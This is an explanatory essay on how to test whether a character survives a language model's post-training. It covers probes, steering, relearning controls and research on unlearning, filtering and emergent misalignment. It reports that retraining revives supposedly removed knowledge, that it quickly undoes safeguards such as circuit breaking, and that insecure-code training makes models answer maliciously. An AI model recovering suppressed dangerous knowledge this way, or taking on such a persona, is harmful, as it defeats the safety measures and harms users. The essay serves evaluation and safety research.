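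A direction for the captain would probably survive post-training too, but it would be weak evidence of how often he appears. Both versions of Gemma were given the same text. A model that can distinguish a captain's speech from a consultant's will have different activations for the two, even if it would never produce the captain's speech unprompted. A model trained on text about other sailors, but not this one, would probably have a similar direction.

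A missing direction is also weak evidence that a character is absent. The method needs answers in character, so it can't find a direction for a role that the model refuses to play. With a full and a partial version of each role, 550 directions were possible, and the three models yielded between 377 and 463. The rest are missing because the model gave too few answers of that kind, possibly because it was unwilling rather than unable. A captain who appears only after a rare phrase might also not show up in the activations for other prompts.

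A model can retain knowledge that probes of its activations do not reliably detect. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), for example, disrupts a model's activations on text about a forbidden subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes trained on the activations of RMU models fail to reach high accuracy, although people can still extract the forbidden knowledge with the right prompts.

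Steering gives more direct evidence, particularly when the steering doesn't specify a character. Told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B answered that it was Qwen. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. The prompt had supplied only the profession, so the name, the career and the claim to be human came from the model. A tester could steer the post-trained model in the same way, ask it "Who am I talking to?" and count how often it answers as a captain.

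If a captain appeared under steering, that would show the weights can produce him, but not how often the model does so without steering. His absence might be a result of the steering itself. Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose when Lu and colleagues steered them hard, and that style could keep a plain-spoken captain from appearing.

The axis can also help a tester choose prompts. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it when the conversation was about emotional problems or the model's own nature. A tester with a limited budget might therefore sample more answers from conversations on those two subjects.

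### Why relearning needs a control

Suppose a tester trains the post-trained model on the captain's speeches, and after only 20 of them he appears in half the answers to "Who am I talking to?". That proves little without the control, since a capable model might learn any new character from a few dozen examples:

| Speeches needed by the post-trained model | Speeches needed by the control | Saving |
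|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 99% |
| 20 | 25 | 20% |

In the first case, the post-trained model almost certainly kept much of the captain. In the second, the control learned the captain from nothing in 25 speeches, so most of the post-trained model's speed comes from general ability. The remaining 20% might come from luck, a small trace of the captain, or better knowledge of ships.

Repeated training runs can rule out luck as the explanation for a result. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. By two measures, the models that learned German and then French lost their German completely. After 4,000 updates on French, their accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about the same as on shuffled audio (25.4%). Their final accuracy on French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for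 models trained only on French.

The models that Plantinga and colleagues retrained on German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models, with a 95% interval from 12.3% to 16.2%. A reduction smaller than the 20% in the invented example can therefore be real, if enough runs show it.

Plantinga and colleagues also had a second control, models that had learned English before French. The German-first models needed 12.8% fewer steps than these. So learning a related language first saved only about 2%, and the rest of the saving depended on German itself.

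However, the models had mostly kept low-level sound processing rather than the language itself. Exchanging layers with a French-only model narrowed the gap most when the layers were the earliest ones, which process features of sound below the level of phonemes. In the captain's case, a small saving could likewise come from retained knowledge of sailors' grammar, even if nothing specific to the captain remained. The matching second control would be a model trained on many sailor characters but not this one.

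### Training on one part and testing another

Relearning tests for language models come mostly from research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. Deeb and Roger objected that relearning time had no reliable baseline, so nobody could tell from the number of training steps whether the knowledge had been hidden or removed. They changed the test so that relearning could not teach the answer. They divided the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten into two sets with as little connection as possible, trained the model on one and tested it on the other. Learning when some events happened doesn't reveal the dates of others, so if the model can give those other dates again, they were still in its weights.

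The main experiments applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy on the second set recovered to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. That ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge remained, because it counts lucky guesses, but most of what the methods had supposedly removed was still there. If the original scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that is 53%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 28% and 35%, so the retrained model would have about 80% of the original's knowledge.

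This design works for the captain if he has an arbitrary detail, such as his ship's name, the Marigold. The tester removes the name from all his speeches, trains the model on what remains, and then asks what his ship is called. General ability can help a model learn his gruff voice but can't supply the name. If the post-trained model often answers "the Marigold" and the control almost never does, the name survived post-training. The control is still necessary in case something in the speeches makes the name easy to guess.

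If the name doesn't return, the evidence is weaker. Deeb and Roger describe a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, so uncovering some leaves the others hidden. In an experiment with random birthdays that the model had learned in a separate round of training, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy for two of the three unlearning methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at most after the same retraining. There may have been almost nothing left to recover, but low scores alone aren't enough to show that.

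The choice of training text also affects the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material helps bring it back. In its tests on Phi-1.5B, a small model, forgotten answers gradually returned under three unlearning methods as retraining continued. A tester might therefore retrain the model on a gruff blacksmith's speeches, written in the captain's sentence patterns, and see whether a captain appears.

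Some newer unlearning methods withstand retraining for longer. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics, then asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps of retraining, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The 9 correct answers are evidence that something survived only if a model that never knew those topics would score lower after the same training.

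### The same answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built the missing control and found that matching its behaviour was not enough to establish removal. They trained one small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the average difference was close to zero.

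The bilingual model now answered like the oracle, which had never learned Korean. Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. They got the same result when the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division.

A third model started from random weights and learned only by imitating the oracle. It picked up Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Its answers were nearly the same as the retrained bilingual model's, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean came from the weights each started with. The two models could still answer a few unusual prompts differently even though the average difference was near zero, but the experiment is strong evidence that we can't tell from ordinary answers whether a capability has left the weights.

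Post-training resembles the retraining of the bilingual model. It starts from the base model's weights, which already contain the captain, and changes the outputs. A trace of him is therefore likely to remain even when nobody can get the model to speak as him.

Distillation trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled that model, rather than the oracle, into one with random weights. The new model relearned Korean substantially more slowly than the suppressed one, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle.

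They also tested starting points between the old weights and random ones:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 with β = 1 it starts afresh. Larger values of α slowed relearning but required more distillation to repair the model. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as an oracle trained from scratch, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The method also slowed relearning in a more realistic test with Gemma 2 2B and knowledge related to dangerous weapons, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test.

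An assistant distilled into a fresh model is therefore more likely to have lost the captain than one post-trained in the usual way. It could still inherit him, because the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities. If those still favour "Aye" at some prompts in the training text, the student will learn that too.

### Leaving the character out of pretraining

The oracle in that experiment was small, and separating Korean from English is easy. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did something similar with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens, and a subject that is much harder to separate. They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then checked some of them. The strictest filter removed 8.42%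 of the documents from the main phase of pretraining.

The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing subject through 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about it. Earlier safeguards, applied after pretraining, typically failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best of those safeguards, but did not change what the filtered models knew. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, much as a model without the captain can play a captain from a description.

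Filtering may work less well for a character. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and found that these models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a filter can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. The captain involves both, since facts about the Marigold might appear in a few hundred documents, but gruff men, ships and people who say they are human appear throughout the training data.

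A model trained without the captain could therefore put together someone much like him in a few steps. Even if he had survived intact, his manner may never produce a larger gap than 20 speeches against 25. The ship's withheld name would be a far more sensitive test.

### A character weighted up, or characters damaged

Retraining can also bring out behaviour that the training text doesn't contain, as the earlier example of insecure code showed. Betley and colleagues, who reported that result in 2025, called it emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the training on four models, with secure code as a control. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored answers to eight open questions from 0 to 100 for alignment (good intentions) and for coherence:

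| Model | Alignment before | After secure code | After insecure code | Coherence after secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

Under the persona selection model, a malicious character was already present and the training increased his weight. If training worked exactly like Bayesian updating, 6,000 examples would raise a character from one in a million to even odds if he were only 0.23% more likely than the assistant to produce each one, since 1.0023⁶⁰⁰⁰ is about a million. In support of this interpretation, Costa and Vicente cite Wang and colleagues, who identified an internal feature that is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering with this feature strengthened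 or weakened the misalignment.

If that reading is right, a tester could probe for the captain with narrow training, for example on terse notes about tides and rigging that have no speaker. If the model then began to claim that it had a ship and a human body, those claims would have come from what it already associated with such notes. The tester would again need a control, because a model that never had this captain might make the same claims based on other sailors in its training data.

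Costa and Vicente argue that the training may also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable. They call this persona-model collapse. It is a third possibility, besides the character becoming rarer or being removed. The captain could remain in the model while the model loses the ability to play him properly.

They tested this by having each model play 100 characters, who rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. After insecure code, the ratings moved to the extremes. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after secure code. Two further measures separate the differences between characters from the wavering within one:

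- Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings, averaged over the statements. It rose by 70% on average after insecure code.
- Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of one character's repeated ratings of the same statement. It fell by 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code.

Robustness is a reciprocal, so a 75% fall means that a character's answers varied about four times as much as before, and a 60% fall means two and a half times as much. Much of the instability therefore came from narrow training of any kind. Insecure code did cause larger swings. After training on it, GPT-4o's ten ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and statement, compared with 2 after secure code and none before the narrow training.

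Costa and Vicente checked whether the models had simply become worse at everything. They detected no loss on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 trials of a simple task with the same answer format. GPT-4o's results on a personality questionnaire were similar. The evidence from the Qwen models is less convincing because the table shows that their coherence fell steeply, and Qwen3's fell even after training on secure code.

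Inside Qwen3, they measured how many directions carried the differences between 1,000 characters. The participation ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. It has the same form as the effective sample size of a set of weights, so ten equally important directions give 10, and one dominant direction gives about 1. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure code than before, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a point. There was one training run of each kind, so another run might give a different gap.

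The case for damage is reasonable for GPT-4o and tentative elsewhere. The rise in susceptibility seems to count against it, since a model that was losing the ability to tell characters apart might give them more similar answers. The shift to extreme ratings could explain the rise, but that shift could also have causes other than damage. Costa and Vicente accept that both readings could be true of one model, which could give a malicious character more probability and also be worse at playing all its characters. All their models had already been through post-training, so the results don't show that ordinary post-training does this kind of harm.

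Damage to the model's ability to stay in character could still be mistaken for a lower probability of the captain appearing. Suppose that post-training leaves 2% of answers opening in the captain's voice, but only one in a hundred of those stays in it long enough to meet the criterion. The measured rate falls from about 2% to 1 in 5,000, so the captain seems a hundred times rarer even though just as many answers open in that voice. Counting the openings separately would reveal this. So would asking both models to play a dozen unrelated characters, such as a blacksmith and a novelist, because general damage should make those characters unsteady too.

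### A model that never had him

The best available evidence that the captain is absent would be that no test can distinguish the post-trained model from one trained without him. To make the comparison, a developer would pretrain two models on the same data in the same order, except that one run replaces every document containing the captain, and then give both the same post-training. A tester would compare how often a captain appears unasked, how quickly each model learns to play the captain, and whether each mentions the Marigold after training on speeches that omit it. The tester would also compare how the models behave when steered away from the assistant and after narrow training on notes about rigging.

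Similar scores on the first comparison would be weak evidence without the others, as the bilingual model showed. Finding no significant difference is not enough either, because a test with few runs might miss a large one. The tester should report the largest difference that the results allow. If the interval runs from 97% to 104% of the speeches that the control needs, it rules out a saving of more than 3% by the post-trained model. Plantinga and colleagues reported an interval of about two percentage points either side of the estimate, which was narrow enough to reveal the lost German but would have been too wide to establish a saving of 1%.

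Every comparison also needs several pairs of models. Two training runs on identical data end with different weights, so the resulting models may learn a captain character at different speeds for reasons unrelated to the character.

Few developers would pretrain a large model twice to settle a question about one character. They could do it with small models to see whether a given kind of post-training tends to remove characters, though a larger model might behave differently. Another control takes less compute and needs only the post-trained model. The tester invents a new character about as complex as the captain, perhaps a lighthouse keeper, then trains a separate copy of the model on each character and compares how quickly the copies learn. If the model learns the captain much faster, it probably kept some of him. If both take equally long, the result is harder to interpret, because the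 lighthouse keeper may not have been exactly as difficult to learn.
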